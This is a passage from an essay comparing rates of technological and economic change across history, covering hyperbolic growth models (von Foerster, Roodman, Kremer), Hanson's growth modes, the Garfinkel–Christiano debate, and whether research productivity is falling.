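In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), the economists Comin, Easterly and Gong measured technology directly. For 1000 BCE and 1 CE, they asked whether people in the territory of each modern country had about a dozen basic technologies, including writing, pottery, metalworking, pack animals, wheeled vehicles, farming, and bronze and iron weapons. They gave equal weight to farming, transport, communications, industry and the military, and scored each country from 0 to 1. For 1500 CE, they used a longer list that included printing, firearms, the magnetic compass and ocean-going ships.

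| Average score | 1000 BCE | 1 CE | 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The Americas | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Scores from before and after 1 CE are not comparable because the later list of technologies is harder, so the lower scores in 1500 do not show that people had lost earlier technologies such as the wheel. The study's measure for the present is not comparable with either set, because it records how intensively people use technologies such as cars and the internet compared with the United States.

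The scores therefore can't be used to calculate factors of change for the two periods, but they roughly date the spread of the basic technologies. In 10,000 BCE almost nobody had anything on the first list apart from some early pottery, so nearly every society would have scored close to zero. By 1 CE the leading civilisations had everything on that list. Western Europe gained nearly a third of the scale in the last thousand years of that period, while the Americas gained less than a tenth.

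The perfect scores rest partly on an assumption. The archaeological atlas behind the figures covers only prehistoric societies, so Comin and colleagues gave the top score to any area with written records of its history. They also recorded only whether a technology was present, not how many people used it, so a country where a few nobles had chariots scores the same for wheels as one where every farmer owned a cart.

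Lists of inventions favour the recent period more, partly because there are many more inventions to list. Max Roser's timeline for Our World in Data draws prehistory as a spiral, with each turn covering 200,000 years. To fit everything in, he had to straighten the line for the last 12,000 years and stretch it again after 1800. But the timeline gives an invention like farming no more space than one like the radio.

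### Health, income and freedom

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for measures closer to how well people live. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), he compared six: life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six change sharply between about 1800 and 1870, and the jump is visible even on a logarithmic scale. He summed up recorded history this way: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened."

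Life expectancy is the strongest part of this case because nearly everyone values a long life. Worldwide, it rose from about 30 years in 1800 to about 66 in 2000, and there is no good evidence of a comparable rise between 10,000 BCE and 1 BCE.

The six measures offer less independent support than six unrelated measures would. Muehlhauser took war-making capacity from Morris, and counting it as wellbeing is odd when most of its growth comes from weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Income and extreme poverty overlap heavily, and early income figures depend on what scholars assume about subsistence. The share of people in democracies was bound to be close to zero before modern democracies existed.

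Muehlhauser also found no usable long-run figures for happiness, social ties or slavery. He guessed that slavery might not follow the same pattern until about 1900. Someone who thinks foragers had close communities and little slavery could accept all his figures and still dispute his summary.

Judged by energy use and city size, change in the two periods looks roughly comparable, or even greater in the earlier one, because farming let people gather far more resources and live together in far greater numbers. Lighting and life expectancy improved little in the earlier period and far more in the recent one, because they depend on controlling physical and biological processes that nobody understood before modern science. Morris's index combines both kinds of measure, which is why its result depends so heavily on the weights.

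### Whether innovation has slowed

These comparisons hold even if change has not kept accelerating over the last two hundred years. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist, argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that it had not. He counted about 7,200 innovations listed in a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined, while American patents per person peaked around 1915.

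Huebner's result depends on the book he used, and its compilers may have missed recent work because its importance was not yet clear. The futurist John Smart objected that much modern innovation happens inside complicated systems, where historians are unlikely to notice it. Huebner also measured innovation per person, but how fast the world changes depends on the yearly total. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so innovation per person could have fallen by three-quarters without reducing that total.

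HYDE's population figures, assuming steady growth between its dates, imply that people lived a combined total of very roughly 450 billion years between 10,000 BCE and 1 BCE, and about as many between 1800 and 2000. Kremer's figures would cut the earlier total by more than half. If the two periods brought similar amounts of change, then on HYDE's figures they also brought similar amounts per year of human life, and the recent period was faster mainly because many more people were alive at once.

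Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, reached a similar conclusion to Huebner's using a different method. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined several lists of milestones, from the origin of the universe to the internet, and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. On this curve, change is fastest around the end of the twentieth century and then slows. But Modis treated the milestones as equally important, so the measured speed of change depends entirely on how closely they are spaced, and people tend to pick more milestones from their own time.

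In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economic historian Robert Gordon argued that daily life in the United States changed more from 1870 to 1970 than in any other period. A typical American house in 1870 had no electricity, running water or indoor toilet, and someone had to carry in the water and fuel. By 1970 nearly all homes had all three, along with refrigerators, telephones and televisions, and Americans could cross the Atlantic by jet. A house from 1970 would need few changes to suit a family today. Gordon thinks progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing.

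Productivity figures support Gordon's view. He found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970. Official statistics undercount the gains from new goods, but he argues that the undercount was larger in the century before 1970, when the new goods included clean water and electric light.

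His account covers only one rich country. Hundreds of millions of people in China and elsewhere got electricity, running water and a telephone only after 1970, so the great change in daily life came later for much of the world. But his account still seriously challenges the expectation that life in rich countries will change faster every decade, since the fastest change there may have ended more than fifty years ago.

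### Change in kind and change in amount

The comparisons so far have been of amounts. Another view is that farming, writing, cities and states changed life more deeply than industry did, because nothing like them had existed before. A factor of increase can't measure a change that starts from nothing. Morris's organisation score for 10,000 BCE, for example, is zero, so no factor can be calculated for its later growth.

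In an example Morris gave 80,000 Hours, someone tells a forager just after the ice age that the world economy will become thirty times larger. The forager might understand the number, but no foraging society could grow that much. People would have to stop moving about in bands of a couple of dozen, settle in permanent villages, catch new diseases, spend their days in the fields, and obey chiefs and eventually kings. The forager's whole way of life had to disappear for the economy to grow thirtyfold, and Morris suspects ours would have to disappear for it to grow thirtyfold from today.

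The boundary was less clear than this suggests, as Morris pointed out. At Sungir, north-east of Moscow, hunter-gatherers buried some of their dead about 32,000 years ago in clothes covered with thousands of beads, along with heavy rods of straightened mammoth tusk. Making these would have taken many hundreds of hours. If the graves dated from 2000 BCE, archaeologists would assume that they belonged to a powerful chief and his family. Some foragers may therefore have had large differences in rank long before anyone farmed.

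Industry also changed the kind of lives people led. In 1800 most people worked on the land, could not read, and expected to lose some of their children. By 2000 most adults could read, most children survived, and nearly half the world's people lived in towns. A historian could reasonably judge these changes to be as important as the first villages and kings, or less important, and no measurement would settle which judgment is right.

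The period from 10,000 BCE to 1 BCE spans about 400 generations, compared with about eight in the two centuries after 1800. Farming spread so gradually that most people in the earlier period lived much as their grandparents had. An American born in 1870 could have grown up carrying water from a well and lived to watch television.

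## Whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps

World output growth averaged about 0.04% a year in the earlier period and 2% in the later one, but these averages don't show how the rate rose. It may have risen continuously as the economy got bigger. It may have jumped twice, first with farming and then with industry. Or it may have risen only once, around industrialisation, after thousands of years with no clear trend.

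The ancient figures are too poor to rule out any of these paths, but each implies a different future. If growth always speeds up with size, it should be speeding up now. If it moves in jumps, another jump could come with little warning. If industrialisation was a one-off, today's growth rate could last a long time or fall.

### Why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

The smooth version has a simple equation, in which *Y* is output, *t* is time in years, and *a* and *b* are constants:

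dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the percentage growth rate, aY^b. If *b* is 0, growth is exponential. Each time the economy doubles, the growth rate doubles if *b* is 1 and rises by 41% if *b* is 0.5.

To find the path, collect the *Y* terms on one side and integrate, starting from today's output, Y₀:

1/Y^b = 1/Y₀^b − abt

The left side, 1/Y^b, shrinks as output grows. The right side falls by *ab* every year, so it must reach zero on a definite date, when output becomes infinite. The number of years until then is 1 divided by the product of *b* and the current growth rate. An economy growing at 3.5% a year with a *b* of 0.55 would have about 52 years left.

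With the same *b*, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. No real economy can keep that up, so the data must eventually diverge from the curve.

### The doomsday curve

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted this equation to world population. They used 24 published estimates from the time of Christ to 1958 and found a *b* of about 1, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* With *b* that close to 1, the equation gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

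In early October 2026 that Friday is a little over five weeks away, but population fell below the curve around 2000, according to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*. Until then the curve had predicted population surprisingly well. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms found that population was ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway between publication and doomsday. For the start of 2000 the curve gives 6.9 billion people, when there were about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2023 it gives 47 billion, six times the true number.

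The growth rate had started falling much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to an Open Philanthropy post by David Roodman. To stay on the curve, growth had to reach 2.1% by 1980 and keep rising every year after that. The number of people kept up with the curve for well over a decade after growth had fallen below the required pace, so anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the curve still held.

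The curve also fit the distant past less well than it seemed to. It gives a population of about 95 million in 1 CE, little more than half the lowest published estimate.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He modelled output rather than population, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and added random shocks that push growth up or down at every moment. Because growth depends on the size of the economy, the effects of these shocks carry forward. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows later growth. Roodman estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

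He then ran the model many times, starting from the output of 10,000 BCE, to generate alternative histories. Output exploded by 3000 BCE in one of twenty sample runs, but in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date across thousands of runs was 1527 CE.

If the model starts instead from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but avoidable, but in the model the probability of avoiding it is about 1 in 10^69. That absurd figure reflects only chance within the model, not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

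Roodman plotted the record with both axes on logarithmic scales and time counted backwards from 2047. The points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples in it. The layout contributes to this smooth appearance because it gives the ninety years from 1947 to 2037 as much width as the roughly nine thousand years from 8000 BCE to 1047 CE.

He also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell among its predictions. If the model were right, his 14 results would be scattered evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four results since 1990 were all low. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower than it predicted.

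The smooth curve that ends in 2047 implies output growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019 and about 8.5% by 2026. Roodman's own figures show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. Even so, the level of output in 2019 was still within 10% of the curve. Similarly, world population in the 1980s was still close to its curve, though its growth rate was already too low.

If the world did follow this curve, output would grow 59-fold, as it did between 1800 and 2000, in roughly the four years from mid-2042 to mid-2046. Roodman doesn't predict that. He thinks the infinities show that the model leaves out something that matters at extremes, such as the time new inventions take to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the model's explosive growth turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy could plunge as well as soar, and may be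 much less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explained the same history without a hyperbola. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided it into a few eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In the simplest version, output is a sum of exponentials, where each *D* is one mode's doubling time and each *c* its starting size:

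Y = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + …

An economy's total growth can speed up even when each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new sector of size 1 inside it doubles every 15 years. After 75 years, the new sector is only 3% of the total, and the whole economy grows by about 0.2% a year. After 150 years, the two parts are nearly the same size, and the whole economy grows by more than 2% a year.

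A plain sum of exponentials fitted De Long's output series well only with four terms, one of which had a 58-year doubling time and no obvious meaning. Hanson preferred a version with three modes that combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (x^p + y^p)^(1/p). When *p* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A high *p* means an abrupt switch to the larger mode, and a *p* near zero means a slow blend. He estimated *p* at 2.4 for the start of farming, a sharp change that makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. His estimate for industry was 0.094, which means a very gradual change.

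| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The odd-looking date for industry follows from the slow blend. In this version, the world was still in transition in 2000, so output was doubling about every 15 years rather than every six. Hanson looked for something that had grown at the new pace before the economy did, and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. He took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode is about how specialists create and share knowledge.

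His model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model had eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a hyperbola. Predicting data it wasn't fitted to is a better test. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the four-term sum forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the next century, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. His preferred version forecast only a 22-fold rise.

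To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the increase in speed would be about as large as the earlier ones. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He took a third ratio from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, output would grow 59-fold in about 14 weeks.

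The date of the next growth mode is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as the brain era did, it will end in 2072. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also gave an example in which there is almost no sign of the new mode in the statistics for 2040, but in 2041 it raises the growth rate by about a twentieth. By 2047 in this example, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

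History offers only two transitions between economic modes, and two ratios can't show how much such ratios vary. The brain figure measures something else, as Hanson acknowledged. The forecast also changed over time. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to a mailing list, gave the next doubling time as between a month and four years. By May 2000 the forecast was a couple of weeks, and in the abstract of a later version Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

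Growth since then has not supported his preferred version either. The economy should have been moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year. Instead, growth has stayed well below even the rate he saw in 2000, which would double the economy every 15 years.

Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials has no mechanism. Taken literally, it means that the beginnings of modern industry already existed two million years ago, growing too slowly for anyone to notice. He also points out that replacing the hyperbola with a series of exponential modes doesn't rule out infinite growth. If each mode is over a hundred times as fast as the last and adds a similar number of doublings, an endless series of modes also reaches infinity on a definite date.

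### Garfinkel's case for a single acceleration

The most direct challenge to the smooth version came from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested whether growth had been rising with the size of the economy since the first farms, and found very little evidence that it had. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around industrialisation, but a single change from a slow-growing economy to a fast-growing one explains that rise at least as well as smooth acceleration does.

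This view requires only a low growth rate before the change, a higher one after it, and a transition lasting a few centuries. Growth before 1500 need not have been steady. Garfinkel thinks it most likely surged and slumped irregularly, beneath a rough ceiling on how fast a farming society could grow.

Much of his case is about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also argued that the figures don't show hyperbolic growth even if one trusts them. He estimated *b* from the population series, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one at a time. The estimate was not significantly different from zero, the value for exponential growth, until he included data from about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

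Longer intervals arguably deserve more weight. When he weighted them more heavily, *b* did come out above zero for most of the series, but that result depended almost entirely on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, the evidence for acceleration disappeared again until around the Industrial Revolution.

He also showed why a good fit to the whole record is weak evidence that growth sped up smoothly. If an imaginary world had no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, fitting the hyperbolic equation to its data would give a clearly positive *b*, even though its growth rate changed only once. Any series with a lasting rise in its growth rate will produce the same result.

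Radiocarbon studies gave Garfinkel another reason to doubt that growth sped up smoothly. Many regional series show a burst of population growth, often around the start of intensive farming, followed by long periods of little growth or even decline. He thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are useless for settling the question.

He noted that economic historians also mostly favour a single transition. If a larger population drives growth, it is strange that industrialisation began in Britain, when China had about thirty times as many people and, on most accounts, almost no technological progress. North and South Korea also show that institutions can hold growth far below what is possible, so a similar barrier may once have held back every society.

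A single acceleration gives no particular reason to expect another. One commenter on the post went further and suggested that the number of transformative inventions is limited, that most of them came in the last two centuries, and that growth will fall back towards zero. But Garfinkel thinks that if the growth rate has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%.

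### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the population figures for 1 CE could be out by a factor of two or more, and that this ruins any comparison of growth before and after that date. He calculated that if the world's population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, and had grown just as fast over the previous ten thousand years, it would have risen 13,000-fold in those earlier years. Population estimates put the actual rise at around fiftyfold, so growth must have sped up. But if the population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which is hardly different from fiftyfold with data this poor.

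Christiano thinks losing those centuries removes only one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration. He considers the hyperbola simpler than a series of separate exponentials because it has fewer adjustable numbers. The better records after 1500 also show growth speeding up over several centuries, and separate exponentials with sharp breaks fit those records very badly.

Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look gradual, especially as industry spread from country to country. He added that maize and potatoes from the Americas had raised population in Europe and China after 1500, a one-off event that makes growth in those centuries hard to interpret. De Long's figures are consistent with both views, because either hyperbolic growth or a slow transition would produce the rise in growth after 1800.

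Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out in the same discussion that world totals can hide sudden changes. A large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. So smooth growth in the total would not show that technology advanced smoothly.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side counts time. Garfinkel's basic regression gave every interval equal weight, whereas Christiano expects growth to accelerate about once every few doublings, however long those take. The thousands of slow years before 1500 make up nearly all of history measured in years but very little of it measured in doublings, so on Christiano's view a lack of acceleration in them means little.

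Roodman fairly objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals 1, when any value above zero still leads to infinity. Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether *b* exceeds zero was the more important question. Roodman in turn found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all of them are over.

Garfinkel makes the stronger argument about the period before 1500, and Christiano concedes most of it. But Christiano described his own reading of the record as "maybe, maybe not", and never claimed that history makes another acceleration likely soon. He still thinks this reading is a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the last few decades. Karnofsky takes a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

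### Christiano's doublings and the 1960s peak

Christiano set out his own view in a short blog post from the late 2010s, *Hyperbolic growth*. He used De Long's output series, without the correction for new goods, to list how long each doubling of output had taken since 1 CE.

| Years taken | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Year it ended** | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |

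AI Impacts found much the same pattern in De Long's data, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy. Christiano thought this pattern would most likely resume eventually. He gave an example in which the economy completes a 20-year doubling in 2025, a 10-year doubling in 2035, a five-year doubling in 2040 and a two-year doubling in 2042, with the next two taking one year and six months. He stressed that he had little idea whether the sequence would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He forecast that the economy would be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years.

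The first step has roughly come true, since output doubled in the 19 years to 2019 on Roodman's figures. But this isn't evidence of acceleration, because growth at the old pace would have given the same result. The second step is a real test, because doubling output between 2025 and 2035 requires average growth of 7.2% a year, well above the 1960s peak of 5.2% in De Long's uncorrected series. If growth stays near 3% until the end of 2027, it will have to average more than 8% over the remaining eight years. If output doesn't double by 2035, the example will be wrong, but the forecast could still be right because it allows several more decades.

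A reader commented under the post that growth may already have peaked. The world economy was growing by about 6% a year in 1965, but after three doublings, growth had fallen to about 3.5%. The reader argued that at every earlier point in the record, three doublings had brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. Growth had also slowed since 1955, when it was a little under 6%, even though the economy had doubled four times since then.

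The 6% figure probably comes from De Long's corrected series, which would exaggerate the drop, but growth also fell in the uncorrected series. On a hyperbola with Roodman's *b* of 0.55, the growth rate would have roughly tripled over three doublings. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) graphs the same break. Doubling times fall almost in a straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stop following it around 1960.

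Christiano counts the slowdown among the main evidence against continuous acceleration, though he notes that Hanson's separate modes did not predict it either. Roodman replies that history contains other slowdowns, and that each ended in a burst of innovation. That is a good answer in calendar time, because sixty years is short compared with the centuries that followed the fall of Rome. It works less well if slowdowns should be measured in doublings, as Christiano argues, because the current slowdown is the only case in his list of a doubling taking longer than the one before.

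The richest countries show even less acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that income per person there has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. World growth nevertheless rose until the 1960s because population was growing faster and poorer countries were catching up. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, so a new acceleration would need another source.

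## Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

A curve can fit past growth closely without explaining why a larger economy should grow faster. The most influential explanation starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, which means that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares computers with software. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. A larger population has more potential inventors, and each invention can help everyone. If better technology also lets more people live, the larger population can invent more, and growth speeds up.

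### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this people-and-ideas feedback into a short model. Output comes from technology, people and land:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *T* is land, which Kremer sets to 1 because it is fixed. The exponent α is less than 1, so each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer often sets α to two-thirds, which means eight times as many people produce only four times as much.

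Income per person is output divided by population, or A/p^(1−α). The model assumes that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, examined the same Malthusian idea, which also lies behind De Long's early income figures. In Kremer's simplest version population adjusts at once. Income therefore never leaves ȳ, and the population that a given technology can support is:

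p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two-thirds the outer exponent is 3, so technology twice as good supports eight times as many people.

Ideas come from people. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, where *g* is research productivity per person:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

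The population equation implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Multiplying the growth rate of technology by that number gives:

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate. This is the hyperbolic equation that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960, with *b* equal to 1, but Kremer gives an economic reason for it.

Kremer estimated from his population series that the growth rate rises by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people. At that rate, a world of 100 million people, his figure for 500 BCE, at first grows by 0.05% a year. Population rises with the cube of technology, so it doubles when technology has improved by 26%, which takes 1,000 years. There are then twice as many potential inventors, so the next 26% improvement takes 500 years, and the one after that takes 250. Each time, the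 extra people absorb the whole gain, and income per person returns to its earlier level.

The table compares these times with how long the world actually took. The actual times come from interpolating between the dates in Kremer's series, with later population counts for the last row.

| Growth of world population | Time at half a point per billion | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 1,000 years | about 1,100 years |
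| 200 to 400 million | 500 years | about 870 years |
| 400 to 800 million | 250 years | about 305 years |
| 800 to 1,600 million | 125 years | about 125 years |
| 1,600 to 3,200 million | 63 years | about 65 years |
| 3,200 to 6,400 million | 31 years | about 41 years |

Kremer estimated the rule from the same series, so a rough match was likely. The doubling to 400 million took much longer than the rule implies, partly because of the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. In Kremer's figures, China's population fell from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300. The delay in the last row has a different cause and has since grown. By the rule, world population should have doubled again to 12.8 billion by about 2020, but it was still below 8 billion.

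Garfinkel raised the puzzle of populous China. Kremer's answer is that ideas spread between countries, however slowly, so the model applies to the whole connected world. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer, because it could use inventions from everywhere.

Another possibility is that technology speeds up by itself, with each invention making the next one easier regardless of population size. Kremer calculated that this could produce the same population record only if doubling the level of technology raised its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

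### A test on isolated regions

Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient population figures also apply to Kremer's estimates, but Kremer had another test that relies less on such figures. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded several land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania.

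If all five regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors. By 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
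| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, but they had boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had none of these, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

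Kremer puts the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by luck at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways and five in 120, and the calculation assumes that every ranking is equally likely if population has no effect. But large continents have other advantages. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia led because it had most of the animals and plants worth domesticating, and because crops could spread easily across its long east–west band of similar climates. The Old World might therefore have come first even if the number of inventors made no difference. However, Diamond attributed Tasmania's simple technology to its small population.

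The model fits the ranking better than the sizes. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to assume research productivity more than six times as high as his world population series suggests. With that value, the model predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the figure in the table. The table's estimate of 14 million people in the Americas is also near the bottom of the published range, and a higher estimate would make the error larger. Kremer could reduce the error by assuming a population of 10 million in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which raises the prediction to 0.2.

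Five cases make it plausible that very small, isolated groups invent less and forget more, but they can't separate the effect of more people from that of more species and more varied land. They also give little support to the exact proportionality in Kremer's equation.

### Rival explanations of the Industrial Revolution

The feedback may explain why the whole world grew faster as its population rose, but not why industry began in eighteenth-century Britain. Kremer thought it plausible that research productivity rose around that time. He found a statistical break at 1800 in his data up to 1960, but not in the whole series. Historians have proposed several more specific causes, which differ in what they imply about another acceleration.

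Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that growth sped up because of better institutions. After England's revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and borrowing, so investors had less reason to fear the king would seize their property or default on his debts. The Dutch Republic had secure property and sophisticated finance earlier, but it didn't industrialise first. If bad institutions had been holding growth back, industrialisation came from removing a barrier, which a country can do only once. Badly governed countries could still catch up, as South Korea did after the 1960s, but there would be little reason to expect growth in the richest countries to speed up again.

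The economic historian Robert Allen emphasises prices instead. British wages were high by the standards of the time and British coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour were profitable in Britain when they would have lost money elsewhere. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 used so much fuel that it made sense mainly at coal mines, but demand from the mines was enough for engineers to keep improving it. Critics reply that many of the spinners whom machines replaced were low-paid women and children. Of the three explanations, Allen's most readily allows for a repeat, because another cheap substitute for something expensive could set off another wave of invention. How much invention followed would depend on how much of the economy's work the substitute could do.

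Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives most weight to a scientific culture. Scholars and craftsmen across Europe exchanged letters and books, and came to believe that studying nature would improve ordinary life. This helps to explain why invention continued, whereas earlier bursts had died away. It explains the first textile machines less well, because they owed little to science. In Kremer's model, such a culture raises *g*, the research productivity of each person. Organised research has since spread to most of the world, so a similar jump would now require a new and much better way of producing ideas.

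None of these explanations rules out the feedback. Industrialisation may have required a large, connected population, but where and when it started may have also depended on institutions, prices or culture.

### The end of the link from output to population

In Kremer's simplest version, living standards never rise, which is clearly wrong for the last two centuries. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses one growth model to try to explain both the thousands of years in which living standards hardly rose and the steep rise that followed in less than two centuries.

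Kremer's fuller version also allows incomes to rise, because population takes time to respond to better technology. While technology improves slowly, population growth can keep up. As technology improves faster, population lags further behind and income per person rises. Human populations can also grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than population can match, more of the gain goes into income.

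In poor societies, population growth increases with income, mainly because fewer people die. In richer societies, it decreases as incomes rise because people have fewer children. Parents' time is worth more, particularly as women's wages rise, and families spend more on educating each child. This change is called the demographic transition. Unlike the setbacks of earlier centuries, it is caused by prosperity rather than war or disease.

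At half a percentage point of growth for every billion people, the world's population would be growing about 4% a year today, but it is growing only about 1%. According to United Nations figures that Jones reports, women in high-income countries were having 1.7 children each in the late 2010s, below the 2.1 that would keep a population steady. The figure was also 1.7 in China, but 2.2 in India and 2.5 worldwide. Fertility has since fallen further in many countries, including China.

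Extra output therefore no longer produces extra people. But the transition did not affect the other half of the feedback, in which more people produce more ideas. World population has more than doubled since its growth rate peaked in 1968, so by Kremer's simple equation, technology should now be improving more than twice as fast as it was then. Gordon's productivity figures for the United States show improvement slowing instead, so something else must have changed.

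### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. Its best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate, about 35% a year, held steady from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period studied each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

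Bloom and colleagues did the same for crop yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual companies, and found falling research productivity almost everywhere. In the United States as a whole, the number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed level or declined.

To compare fields, Jones uses an equation in which *R* is the number of researchers:

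(dA/dt)/A = R^λ/A^β

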